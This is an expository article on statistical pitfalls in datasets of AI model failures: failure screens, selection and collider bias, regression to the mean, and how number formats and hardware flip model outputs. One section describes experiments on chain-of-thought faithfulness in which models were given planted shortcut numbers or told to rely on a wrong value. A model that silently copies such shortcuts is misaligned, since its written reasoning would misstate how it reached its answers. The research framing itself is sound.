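# Selection bias and hardware dependence in datasets of model failures

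## What is a dataset of model failures?

A dataset of model failures, or failure set, is a collection of cases in which a person or program scored an AI model's output as wrong or unwanted. The cases may be exam questions, programming tasks, photographs, conversations or bug reports. Researchers build failure sets because a benchmark score (the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly) shows how often a model goes wrong but very little about where or why.

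A dataset of model failures contains cases chosen because a model got them wrong, whereas most datasets choose cases for properties of the cases themselves. This makes a failure dataset harder to interpret, because it leaves out the cases the model got right, which readers need for comparison. A model's output also depends partly on chance and on the hardware, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one processor and incorrectly on another.

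### What counts as a failure

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, a system that searches for questions a language model gets wrong, give a formal definition. A model f receives an input x, and a verifier V compares the output f(x) with a reference answer y\*(x). The model fails on x when V(f(x), y\*(x)) = 0. Writing the output as f(x) treats it as a function of the model and the input alone, which in practice it is not. A complete definition needs a fourth ingredient:

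F(m, x, s, e) = 1 if the scoring rule s rejects the output of model m on input x under execution setup e, and 0 otherwise.

The scoring rule includes the reference answer and the method for comparing the model's output with it. The execution setup is everything that determines the computation besides the input and the model's weights (its learned numbers): hardware, software versions, numerical precision, batch size (how many requests the machine processes together) and decoding settings (how the model selects words).

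An experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows how the four interact. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one Qwen3 language model 1,000 times, with settings that should make the model always pick its top-scoring word. The answers were identical until they reached Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

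Now suppose a grader who insists on the borough. Eight runs fail. Changing any one of the four ingredients can rescue them:

- **Scoring rule:** a grader who accepts the city passes all eight.
- **Input:** a prompt that asks for the borough makes "New York City" an unlikely reply.
- **Model:** another model may score "Queens" so far ahead that the alternative never appears.
- **Execution setup:** the same request, sent while the server handles a different number of other requests, will very probably return "Queens".

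The grader is invented, but real cases are easy to find for the two ingredients that people tend to forget. One of the 2,500 expert-level questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) concerns metal fatigue, and its reference answer assumes 10⁷ load cycles. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 10⁶ is an equally standard choice, so a model that picks it fails regardless of how well it reasons. For the execution setup, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan et al., 2026) ran the small model Qwen2.5-3B on a set of school mathematics problems and changed only the number format. The final answer went from right to wrong or the reverse on 19% of the problems.

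### Tokens, logits and number formats

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. The alternative is random sampling, which first turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

T is the temperature. A high T evens out the probabilities, and as T approaches 0 the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature 0". The random draws come from a pseudo-random generator, which starts from a number called the seed. A fixed seed repeats the same draws but does not guarantee the same text, because the logits can shift a little between runs.

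They shift because computers round numbers. A processor stores each number with a limited number of binary digits. FP32 keeps 23 digits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10, and BF16 keeps 7 and uses the remaining bits to cover a wider range of sizes. TF32, a format for matrix multiplication on Nvidia processors, has as many digits as FP16 and the range of FP32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loss with 1.00012, which FP32 stores with an error of about 0.00000004 and both FP16 and BF16 store as 1. Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

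Errors this small matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. The logit margin, the difference between the two highest logits, measures how close they are. Yuan and colleagues show two BF16 runs of one model on one question. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature 1, the margin equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it was about 0.12 in the first run and practically zero in the second. Greedy decoding chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word. A flip is a change in the decision or score of one case when only the execution setup changes.

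### Three ways of collecting failures

The most common source of cases is a pool of existing questions. A failure screen is a rule that keeps a case only if one or more models fail on it. The models used for screening are called filter models, and the cases that remain are called survivors. Screens vary widely in strictness. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, removes a question if any of four filter models answers it correctly. *ARCH-B* (2026), another benchmark for models that read images, sends a question to manual review if at most half of its filter models answered it correctly. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which studies language models that judge other models' answers, keeps an item if at least one of seven judges is mistaken. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) applies a similarly loose rule to tasks from public benchmarks.

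| Dataset | Pool | A case survives if | Survivors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KMMMU* | 68,214 | all four filter models fail | 3,466 | 5% |
| *ARCH-B* | 2,200 | at least two of four fail | 1,013 | 46% |
| *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* | 2,092 | at least one of seven fails | 245 | 12% |
| Saban | 2,664 | at least one of four fails | 1,253 | 47% |

*FailureScope* is a fairly typical screened set. Saban took up to 500 tasks from each of six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Of the 18 models in the results, six ran on all the tasks, including the four filter models (two from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family and two of Anthropic's Claude models). For the other twelve, Saban used an archived public leaderboard that covers only three of the benchmarks. This left 55.2% of the entries in the table of tasks and models empty, and Saban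 filled each gap with the model's average. The aim is to group tasks by which models fail on them, in order to find kinds of weakness that appear across benchmarks.

All four filter models failed on 836 of the 1,253 survivors. MMLU (a general-knowledge test) and MBPP (a set of short Python exercises) account for 809 of the 836, a count obtained by subtracting the tasks on which the models disagreed from each benchmark's total. Saban doesn't explain this result, which is strange because Phan and colleagues reported that leading models already exceeded 90% on MMLU in early 2025. A fault in the scoring seems more likely than a collapse in general knowledge. Saban also reports that GPT-5.4 fails 96% of the time on a group of questions about business governance, while the much older Llama-3 70B, whose scores came from the leaderboard, fails 7% of the time. This contrast also suggests a scoring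 fault but doesn't prove one, because the screen itself favours models outside the filter.

Collectors can also write new cases until a model fails. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues asked subject experts for original questions and rejected any that leading models could answer. Human reviewers then checked the rest. Huang and colleagues automate the writing with a system that alternates between proposing questions on unexplored topics and making small changes to a question that has already led to failures. It puts more effort into areas where failures keep turning up. Starting from MMLU questions, it reached an error rate of 38% for Gemini-2.5-flash and 65% for GPT-4o-mini. Those rates depend as much on the search as on the models, because the search is designed to find failures.

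*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* contains both screened and rewritten items. Its 245 screened items are, by its own account, biased towards those that are difficult for current judges. To counter this, a language model rewrote other items so that both candidate answers had visible flaws, which worked in 139 of 288 attempts. Invented facts are the planted error in 62% of the screened items and 28% of the rewritten ones. The rewritten items have a more even mix partly by design, because they started from a stratified sample, but error counts from the two subsets would still give very different pictures of what judges get wrong.

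The remaining method is to collect reports from users. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected all 5,302 issues from the official GitHub pages of three open-source language model families, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. A search for words such as "error", "crash" and "slow" narrowed these to 2,176. Two researchers read those and removed feature requests, general questions and duplicates, leaving 1,180. A closer reading of logs and discussions confirmed 705 failures. The paper defines a failure as a deviation from expected behaviour that a user reports during fine-tuning (further training on the user's own data) or ordinary use.

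This definition covers much more than wrong answers. Crashes make up 61.1% of the 705 reports, and incorrect functionality, mostly garbled or repetitive text, makes up 33.9%. Yu and colleagues attribute 320 of the reports to the user's environment, such as clashing library versions or too little memory. In one case, a user had compressed a model to lower precision and ran it at a very low temperature, which made the probability calculation overflow and the program stop. That failure came entirely from the execution setup, and there was no answer to score.

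User reports have the advantage of coming from real use, but they cannot give a failure rate, because nobody files a report when a model works. For *AIFaultBench*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026) sampled 1,000 of 977,172 closed GitHub issues in AI software projects and kept 770 usable bug reports. They warn that the resulting proportions describe their dataset and not AI software in general. They tried to reproduce every bug, requiring three matching runs, and succeeded with 652. Of the other 118, 46 needed hardware, data or other resources that the team lacked, and 72 did not show the reported behaviour or ran into version changes or nondeterminism.

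### A single label and a failure probability

A screen labels each case pass or fail, which can take as little as one run. The failure probability, by contrast, is the share of repeated runs in which a given model, under given settings, fails on a given case. For the Feynman prompt and the strict grader, it is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%. If the experimenter fixes everything, including the seed and the load on the server, the failure probability can only be 0 or 1. Values in between come from whatever the experimenter does not fix.

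The difference affects which cases a dataset keeps. Suppose a case has a failure probability of 0.5 and runs are independent. A screen that runs the model once keeps the case half of the time. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, has a hard subset limited to questions that GPT-4o-mini fails in all eight attempts. Our example would qualify with probability 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, and even a case with a failure probability of 0.9 would qualify only 43% of the time. Running a case several times does not help much if the collector then discards the detail. In a separate part of *FailureScope*, on long conversations, Saban ran each model five times per case and split the results at a pass rate of 0.5, so a case with three failures gets the same label as one with five.

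### What people use failure sets for

The most visible use of these datasets is to make harder benchmarks, as in *KMMMU* and *Humanity's Last Exam*. For this use, the questions that survive filtering must be valid and hard for models other than the filter models, and the filter models' failures alone don't establish either. *ARCH-B* acknowledges that a question every filter model misses may be difficult, ambiguous or invalid, and sends such questions to human reviewers. Reviewers can still miss errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* closely examined 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or physically impossible.

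Other researchers want to explain errors. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts failures from 35 datasets into categories, using about 10% of the failed cases for each pair of model and dataset. *KLEAR* (2026) does the same for 5,808 incorrect answers to Korean benchmarks and attributes 3,422 to missing or misremembered knowledge, 1,736 to misapplied knowledge, and 342 to defective questions. Such categories explain errors only if they reflect the models rather than the procedure that assigns them. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found that "Compositional Collapse" was the most common category for all twelve models it examined, and concluded that this was "mostly a result about the classifier". Explaining errors also requires comparing them with correct answers, because a feature that is equally common in both can't explain the errors. Huang and colleagues therefore pair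 failures at the edge of each group with the most similar questions that the model got right.

Failure sets are also used to train and test error detectors, which are programs that flag a faulty answer or a faulty step within one. *MedPRMBench* tests detectors that score each step of medical reasoning. A detector requires correctly labeled examples of both faulty and correct output, and how their proportions relate to those in real use must be known. Otherwise, the false alarm rate on the test set will be misleading. Retraining the failing model similarly requires passing cases as well as failures. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system for improving small language models already in service, pairs each failure set with a set of passing cases 30 to 100% as large, to catch anything the retraining breaks.

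Finally, people compare models by their failures. Saban reports that a ranking of a new model's weak areas based on 50 tasks spread over the *FailureScope* groups has a rank correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from all the tasks (1 would be perfect agreement). With 50 random tasks, the correlation is 0.34. A comparison is fair only if every model faces the same cases under the same scoring rule and a comparable execution setup, and the choice of cases favours none of them. Counts of user reports are far from meeting these conditions. Of the 705 failures that Yu and colleagues confirmed, 449 came from Qwen and 86 from DeepSeek, and they attribute the gap to factors such as the size of each user community, release dates and popularity.

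## What goes wrong when cases are chosen by their output?

Suppose a researcher has 300 questions that a language model answered wrongly, and no record of the questions it answered correctly. The researcher can sort the 300 into kinds and count each kind, but can't tell from them alone how often the model fails, which features of a question make failure more likely, or whether two causes of failure are related.

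As with user reports, the 300 give no failure rate, because they could have come from 1,000 attempts or from 100,000. Features raise a similar problem. Say that 40% of the failed questions contain a negation, as in "which of these is not a mammal?". Whether negation matters depends on how common it is among all the questions. As before, F is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Let A be 1 for a question with a negation and 0 for one without. Bayes' rule gives

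P(F = 1 | A = 1) / P(F = 1 | A = 0) = [P(A = 1 | F = 1) / P(A = 0 | F = 1)] ÷ [P(A = 1) / P(A = 0)]

If 40% of the questions in a failure set contain a negation, the ratio of questions with a negation to those without is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Dividing this by the same ratio among all questions gives the failure rate of questions with a negation relative to the rest, but the second ratio can't be calculated from the failures alone. If 10% of all questions contain a negation, the second ratio is about 0.11, and questions with a negation fail six times as often as the rest. If 40% do, both kinds fail equally often. If 70% do, questions with a negation fail less than a third as often.

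### The selection gap

The same reasoning works for any property that has a value for every case, such as the length of a question or another model's score on it. The selection gap is the average of the property over the selected cases minus its average over all cases. Since F is 0 for every pass, multiplying A by F removes the passes, and the average among failures is E[AF] / P(F = 1), where E stands for the average over all cases. Subtracting the overall average gives the gap for failures:

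Δ_fail = E[AF] / P(F = 1) − E[A] = (E[AF] − E[A] P(F = 1)) / P(F = 1) = Cov(A, F) / P(F = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, F), is positive if the property tends to be higher in cases that fail and negative if it tends to be lower. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the same identity for the selection of correct answers. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds whatever makes the cases fail.

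To get the gap for passes, replace F with 1 − F. This reverses the sign of the covariance, so Δ_pass = −Cov(A, F) / P(F = 0), and therefore

P(F = 1) Δ_fail + P(F = 0) Δ_pass = 0

When a property is correlated with failure, its average among the failures and its average among the passes both differ from the average for the full pool, and the gap is larger for the smaller group. If 5% of cases fail, the gap for failures is 19 times the gap for passes, in the opposite direction. For example, suppose half the questions in a pool include a chart, and the correlation between having a chart and failing is only 0.1. With a 5% failure rate, charts appear in 71.8% of the failures and 48.9% of the passes. The passes look almost the same as the full pool, but someone who looked only at the failures would probably think that charts were the model's main problem. In general, the gap for failures is ρσ√((1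 − p)/p), where ρ is the correlation between the property and failure, σ is the property's standard deviation and p is the failure rate. If the correlation stays the same while a model improves, its remaining failures become less and less like ordinary cases.

Selection also distorts regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another. For example, economists can observe wages only for people who work. A woman with little schooling is more likely to take a job if her wage offer is unusually good for that level of schooling, so a regression on working women alone can understate how much schooling raises wages. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treated this as an omitted-variable problem. Selection makes the average of the unexplained part of the wage vary with schooling, and a regression that omits this average attributes its effect to schooling.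 He proposed estimating that average first and then including it in the regression.

Much the same happens with failed questions. If a model fails a question that needs only simple reasoning, there is a good chance that something else made it hard, such as confusing wording. A failure set will therefore make simple questions look more confusingly worded than they generally are.

### Two unrelated causes that look related

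This last effect is collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and selecting cases by its value can make unrelated causes look related. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Collider scope* with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but if the bell has rung and one coin shows tails, the other must show heads.

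Statisticians usually credit the idea to Berkson's *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). He pointed out that two diseases that are independent in the general population can appear associated among hospital patients (Snoep, Morabia and colleagues, 2014, *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy and a guide to a history*). His example, according to the Catalog of Bias, was gallbladder disease and diabetes. The association can appear because either disease can bring a person to hospital.

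Suppose we build a failure set from 1,000 questions, of which 20% contain a negation and 20% need a long calculation, independently of each other. The model fails on every question with at least one of these features.

| | Long calculation | No long calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 40 fail | 160 fail |
| No negation | 160 fail | 640 pass |

The model fails 360 questions, or 36%. Of the 200 failures with a negation, 40 need a long calculation, or 20%, the same share as in the full pool. All 160 failures without a negation need a long calculation, because the model would otherwise have passed them. The correlation between the two features is 0 in the pool and −0.8 among the failures.

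Choosing cases by their output also shifts the averages. Long calculations appear in 20% of all cases, but in 55.6% of the failures and none of the passes, so the selection gaps are 35.6 and −20 percentage points. These gaps always cancel when weighted by each group's share of the cases, here 36% for failures and 64% for passes.

A researcher with only the 360 failures might wrongly conclude that negation protects the model from calculation errors, or that questions with negations usually involve little arithmetic. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) stress in *Collider stratification bias II* that such an association reflects no causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced the data. Autopsy data are a close parallel in medicine because they cover only people who have died. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a professor's claim, based on autopsy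 data, that arteriosclerosis and cancer were negatively correlated. Two critics then showed with a simple numerical example that different risks of death could produce this pattern even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

Real causes rarely guarantee a failure. They usually raise its probability, and the size of the bias then depends on how they combine. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, model the probability of selection (S = 1) given two variables X and Y as

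log P(S = 1 | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

The odds ratio measures the association between X and Y. It is the odds of Y when X is present divided by the odds of Y when X is absent, and a value of 1 means no association. Under this model, the odds ratio among the selected cases equals the odds ratio among all cases multiplied by exp(δ₃). The bias disappears when δ₃ = 0, which happens when each cause multiplies the probability of selection by the same factor whether or not the other cause is present.

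Suppose that two features are independent in the pool, and that a model fails 4% of questions with neither feature and 16% of questions with exactly one. If the effects add up, each feature adds 12 percentage points and a question with both fails 28% of the time. If they multiply, each feature quadruples the failure rate and a question with both fails 64% of the time.

| How the effects combine | Failure rate with both | Odds ratio among failures | Odds ratio among passes |
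|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 28% | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| They multiply | 64% | 1.00 | 0.49 |

So selecting failures can create a strong false association where selecting passes creates almost none, and the reverse can also happen. We therefore can't use a study of one kind of selection to estimate the size of the collider bias in the other. We also can't determine which row applies from the failures alone, because calculating failure rates requires data on the passes.

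Munafò and colleagues argue that selection can distort associations as well as averages, using data from a British study of mothers and children. In the full study, a genetic score for smoking had no association with whether a mother had a degree (odds ratio 1.01). In a subset chosen because DNA samples were available, the odds ratio was 1.20 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.41). Mothers were less likely to be in the subset if they had smoked and more likely if they had a degree. The interval is wide, so chance may explain part of the difference. In their simulations, the bias was small in absolute terms but often statistically significant with about 500,000 participants. Screening for failures selects much more sharply than volunteering for a study does, because it excludes every pass.

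### How large is the gap in practice?

Difficulty can produce a selection gap without a collider. A model is more likely to fail on hard questions, which may also tend to have some other property, such as long answers. The failures will then contain a higher proportion of long answers than the pool does, even if length has no effect on correctness. This is called difficulty confounding, because difficulty is a confounder, or common cause, of length and failure. Unlike the false association between negation and long calculation, the association between length and failure also exists in the full pool, but it doesn't show that length causes failure.

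Pan and Pan measured a selection gap directly in research on chain-of-thought faithfulness. The gap is the change in a test's result when researchers include only questions that the model answered correctly, as some do. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and it is faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. One way to test this is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match.

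The test problems were computer-generated arithmetic problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, two to four levels deep. Each model first solved the original problem. In a separate request, it received the same problem with one intermediate value overwritten, for example with the third step fixed at 12. A program calculated the correct answer to the edited problem, and the model "complied" if it gave that answer. Compliance can therefore be measured on every problem, including those the model originally got wrong. All the main runs used greedy decoding, and a missing or unreadable response to the edited problem counted as non-compliance.

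Two deployments from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek made enough mistakes to be informative. A deployment is a model as served through a particular provider's interface. The figures below for correct answers are Pan and Pan's, and those for failures are derived from their counts. The selection gap is in brackets, in percentage points.

| Deployment | Problems | Failures | Compliance, all | Compliance, correct answers | Compliance, failures |
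|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 21 | 44.0% | 45.6% (+1.6) | 38.1% (−5.9) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 67 | 55.5% | 57.9% (+2.4) | 50.7% (−4.8) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 485 | 50.7% | 58.1% (+7.4) | 42.9% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 155 | 52.7% | 58.6% (+6.0) | 47.1% (−5.6) |

Selecting correct answers raised the compliance rate in all four deployments. For GLM-5.3, the main run, the gap was 7.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). The interval for DeepSeek-v4-flash barely excludes zero (0.2 to 11.8), and the other two include it. Pan and Pan also pooled the four deployments with a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines the results of several groups without mixing their cases. The odds of compliance were 70% higher when the model had answered the original problem correctly (pooled odds ratio 1.70). Much of this result comes from GLM-5.3, but the association remains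 without it (p = 0.025).

The result for correct answers exactly determines the result for failures, because the two gaps must sum to zero when weighted by the shares of correct answers and failures. GLM-5.3 failed on almost half of the problems, so its two gaps are nearly the same size. GLM-5.2 failed on only 21%, so its gap of 1.6 points for correct answers corresponds to a gap of 5.9 points for failures, although the latter is very uncertain because there were only 21 failures. The pooled odds ratio for failures compared with correct answers is the inverse, 1/1.70, or 0.59.

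The size of the gap may not generalise. Complying in this experiment means solving a second problem that closely resembles the first, and a model that can solve one can often solve the other. A positive gap is therefore not surprising, and a different property could have a much larger gap or none. Pan and Pan also tried logic circuits, but GLM-5.3 got 99.5% of them right, which left almost no failures to select. They did not test ordinary language, where a program usually can't work out the correct answer to an edited question. Leaving out missing responses reduces the GLM-5.3 gap only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.1 points.

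To see how much of the gap went together with difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by their number of editable operations, D. The law of total covariance splits the association into a part between groups and a part within them:

Cov(A, F) = Cov(E[A | D], E[F | D]) + E[Cov(A, F | D)]

For GLM-5.3, the part between groups was 42.8% of the gap, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The percentage is the same for the gap in failures, because counting failures instead of correct answers reverses the sign of both parts. The GLM-5.3 estimate is rough, with an interval of 26.8% to 69.1%. The estimate for DeepSeek-v4-flash, 21.9%, is too imprecise to use.

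The 42.8% figure is also not the share of the gap that difficulty causes. Accuracy fell steadily from 75% on problems with one operation to 30% on those with eleven, but compliance fell from 92% at one operation to 32% at seven and then rose to 55% at eleven, so the number of operations is an imperfect measure of difficulty. When Pan and Pan grouped the problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share was 26.6%. The rest of the gap could come from aspects of difficulty that neither measure captures, or from something else.

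One candidate is a collider, a variable with two causes that can look related when cases are selected by it. Here the collider is correctness, since a model can reach a correct answer by working through the steps or by a shortcut, such as copying a number from the prompt. To make a shortcut available, Pan and Pan planted a number in the problems that usually matched the correct answer and stayed the same after the edit. A model that copied it would often get the original problem right and the edited one wrong. Their detector found no shortcut use in the main runs, so these runs did not test the collider path. The detector also can't rule out shortcut use, since it misses a model that copies a correct number without mentioning it.

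In a smaller, separate probe, Pan and Pan told models to rely on a stated value that was wrong. DeepSeek-v4-pro relied on it in all 12 cases and answered every one incorrectly. A researcher who kept only correct answers would discard all 12 cases and see no shortcuts, while one who kept only failures would include them all and overestimate how common shortcuts are.

In Pan and Pan's theory, selection can also reverse the ranking of two models. In a constructed example, one model complies in 45% of all cases and another in 70%, but among correct answers the first complies in 50.4% and the second in 30.8%. The reversal depends on shortcuts being common. A simplified version of the theory predicted gaps 6 to 12 times larger than the real ones, so the reversal is better treated as a possibility than as an expected result.

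Pan and Pan checked which cases 18 papers on faithfulness and related topics had used. The selection often differs between analyses in the same paper. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts only in correct answers to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, but another of their analyses used all the question pairs they had kept. Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used correct reasoning for MMLU and a balanced mix of right and wrong answers for MATH, a set of competition problems. Other papers select cases by the model's behaviour. Tutek and colleagues (2025) kept cases in which a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues (2025) kept those in which a hint changed the model's answer to the one hinted at. When the hint is wrong, Chen and colleagues' rule selects only failures. Pan and Pan did not draw the 18 papers at random, so their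 review can't show how common any of these rules is.

### When selection does no harm

Selecting only failures is harmless if the question is only about failures. For example, a team that wants to know which kind of failure its users meet most often can count the kinds in a complete or random collection of failures, without any passes. Selection also doesn't bias the average of a property that is uncorrelated with failing, but the researcher needs at least some passes or the average over the full pool to check that there is no correlation.

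Heckman noted that if every observation has the same probability of inclusion, selection biases only the intercept (the constant term) of a regression, not the slopes. Failure screens seldom meet this condition, because the features that researchers want to study usually make failure more or less likely.

Odds ratios are more robust. If the effects of two causes on the failure rate multiply, the odds ratio between the causes is the same among failures as in the pool. Gkatzionis and colleagues show that a risk ratio, which compares probabilities instead of odds, can change even when δ₃ = 0. The odds ratio between a feature and failure itself also stays the same if a collector keeps, say, every failure and a random 5% of the passes, because the 5% cancels out. Medical researchers rely on this in case-control studies, and it is the reason for adding passing cases to a failure set as controls.

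Running an experiment doesn't always remove selection bias. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) shows that selection doesn't change an experiment's result if it is independent of the outcome each case would have under the treatment. If it isn't, researchers can sometimes correct the result with outside data. In the paper's example, a drug trial recruits severely ill patients with a probability of 70% and mildly ill ones with a probability of 30%. If the researchers know how common severe illness is in the population, they can average the two groups' recovery rates, weighting each by that group's share of the population.

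This repair works when a measured variable, here severity, accounts for the selection. A failure screen selects on the outcome, and measured features are unlikely to account for that completely. Suppose a developer tries a new prompt on only the questions that a model failed with the old one. These questions are harder than average, so the new prompt's success rate will probably be lower than on the full pool. The comparison with the old prompt, however, is biased in favor of the new one, because the old prompt scores zero on these questions by construction. Some of the apparent gain will be regression to the mean.

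## How many of the collected cases would fail again?

A failure set collected from one run contains both cases that the model nearly always fails and cases that it usually passes but happened to fail that time. One run isn't enough to tell them apart.

Suppose a model fails with probability 0.9 on 100 prompts, which we will call the stable failures, and with probability 0.1 on another 900. One run yields about 90 failures from each group, so half of the 180 collected cases are prompts that the model gets right nine times out of ten. If we then run all 1,000 prompts again without changing anything, and the runs are independent, we can expect these results:

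| | Fail in the second run | Pass in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in the first run (180) | 90 | 90 |
| Passed in the first run (820) | 90 | 730 |

Half of the collected cases now pass, and 90 earlier passes now fail. The failure rate is 18% both times, so the benchmark score does not show these changes. But the two failure sets share only 90 of the 270 cases that appear in either, a Jaccard index of one third. Anyone who compares failure sets from two machines or two number formats needs this baseline, because in this pool an index of one third would not be evidence that the machine mattered.

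### The expected rerun failure rate

Let p be the failure probability of a case, with E again the average over the pool. A case enters the failure set with probability p, and it fails in both of two independent runs with probability p². The expected share of collected cases that fail again is therefore

r = E[p²] / E[p]

In the example, E[p] is 0.18 and E[p²] is 0.09, so r is 0.5. Since E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p), we can also write

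r = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

The last term is the selection gap for failures when the property is "fails in a second run". Here it is 32 percentage points, which added to the pool's 18% means that 50% of the collected cases would fail again. If every case had the same failure probability, the variance would be zero and the collected cases would fail no more often than the rest. If every case either always failed or always passed, all the collected cases would fail again. With failure probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, two thirds would.

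This is regression to the mean. The collected cases failed 100% of the time in the run that selected them, 82 points above the pool average, but only part of that excess remains in a second run. The fraction that remains equals the correlation between the results of the two runs. In the example the correlation is 0.39, so the expected failure rate in the second run is 0.39 × 82 = 32 points above the pool average.

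The fraction of failures that recur, r, also determines the overlap between two failure sets. For large sets, the Jaccard index is about r / (2 − r). Small amounts of instability lower it noticeably, and it is only 0.82 when 90% of the failures recur.

We can't tell from the runs that selected the cases how many failed by chance. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each. A few will land heads every time, and we can't distinguish them from two-headed coins without flipping them again.

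Engstrom and colleagues examined a real case, ImageNet-v2, which is a second test set for the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Image classifiers scored 11.7 points lower on it than on the original. Its builders had tried to match the two sets on the share of annotators who agreed with each photograph's label, which they estimated from about ten annotators per photograph. Most of the candidate photographs probably had lower agreement than the originals, so many of those that seemed to match did so only because their few annotators happened to agree with the label unusually often. With 40 new annotators per photograph, agreement was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of the drop, plus or minus 1.5, remained unexplained.

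### Stricter and looser screens

A collector can run each prompt several times and keep only those that fail every time. With k runs per prompt, the expected share of kept prompts that fail again on the next run is E[p^(k+1)] / E[p^k]. The table applies this rule and others to the 1,000 prompts.

| Rule | Cases kept | Stable failures kept | Other cases kept | Share that fail again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
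| At least one failure in four runs | 410 | 100 | 310 | 30% |
| One failure in one run | 180 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| At least two failures in three runs | 122 | 97 | 25 | 74% |
| Three failures in three runs | 74 | 73 | 1 | 89% |

Requiring three failures in a row removes almost all the unlucky cases, but it also loses 27 of the 100 stable failures. Those 27 are no easier than the other 73 but happened to pass at least once. The majority rule loses only three stable failures but keeps 25 unlucky cases.

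Collectors who want many cases often use loose rules for what counts as a failure. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained a small language model on programs whose output it had predicted wrongly at least once in four attempts. Schröder notes that a program the model gets right 90% of the time has a 34% chance of passing this filter. Including such programs did little harm in that study, because the training used the correct outputs, which are useful even for programs the model usually gets right. It would matter much more in a study of what the model can't do.

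Even a long series of failures doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran the model Qwen3-8B 128 times on each of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and it never solved 25 of them. In another 128 runs per problem, the same model, unchanged, solved seven of those 25, once each. Failing 128 times in a row is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%.

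### How often do real failures recur?

The answer depends partly on whether "again" means any failure or the same failure. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures from systems in which several language-model agents share a task, such as finding information on the web. They reran each task from the beginning, at temperature 0 and with no information about the earlier attempt. Only 6.9% of the failed tasks passed within three attempts, so nearly all of these failures were stable in the sense used so far. However, the system failed in the same way in only 68% of the reruns, and in the same way all three times for only 41% of the cases. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and an audit suggests it occasionally missed a match, but a catalogue of how these systems fail would still look rather different after a second run.

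Luan and colleagues also reran 54 tasks that had passed, three times each. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. When nothing changes between runs, the expected number of cases that switch from pass to fail equals the number that switch from fail to pass. About 28 passes turned into failures in each round of reruns, and 37 failures turned into passes at some point in three rounds. Failures outnumbered passes about ten to one, so similar numbers of switches make up a much larger share of the passes, which can make passes seem far less stable than failures.

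Stability also varies between models. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tests agents on scientific programming tasks, and 28% of its model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within three attempts. A Gemini model's result changed on 33 of 85 tasks, while Astra's changed on eight.

The mix of failure types can shift even when the overall rate does not. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, had an overall failure rate of 28.9%, which varied by only about 0.3 points across three runs. On its more realistic exam, tool and runtime problems made up 15.9% of the failures in the first run and about 8% in each of the next two. Someone who collected failures only from the first run would have found these problems about twice as common as in either later run.

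### Why a useless fix appears to work

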